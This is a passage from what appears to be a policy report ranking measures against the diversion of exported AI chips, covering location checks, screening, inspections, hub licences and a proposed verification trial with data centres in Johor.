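| 5 | Location checks | The Super Micro scheme, in hindsight | No centrifuge precedent and little experience |
| 6 | Screening and trade-secret law | The TSMC arrests | Usually late, and hard on innocent workers |
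| 7 | Reducing demand | Libya's decision to disarm | Chips have too many ordinary uses |

Supplier checks come first because suppliers are involved before the goods leave and often know more than officials do. These checks need the second measure to be fully effective, since a refusal in one country is of little use if a competitor in another takes the order. Inspections rank above hub licences because an inspector can discover that a licence application was false. However, BIS will know much better where to send its inspectors once buyers in Malaysia have to apply for licences.

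Location checks rank fifth because nobody has yet run them on a large number of exported chips, but they could easily move up. A trial with a few willing data centres in Johor would show how often machines that haven't been diverted fail to respond. If that were rare, BIS could reserve most of its visits for machines that didn't respond.
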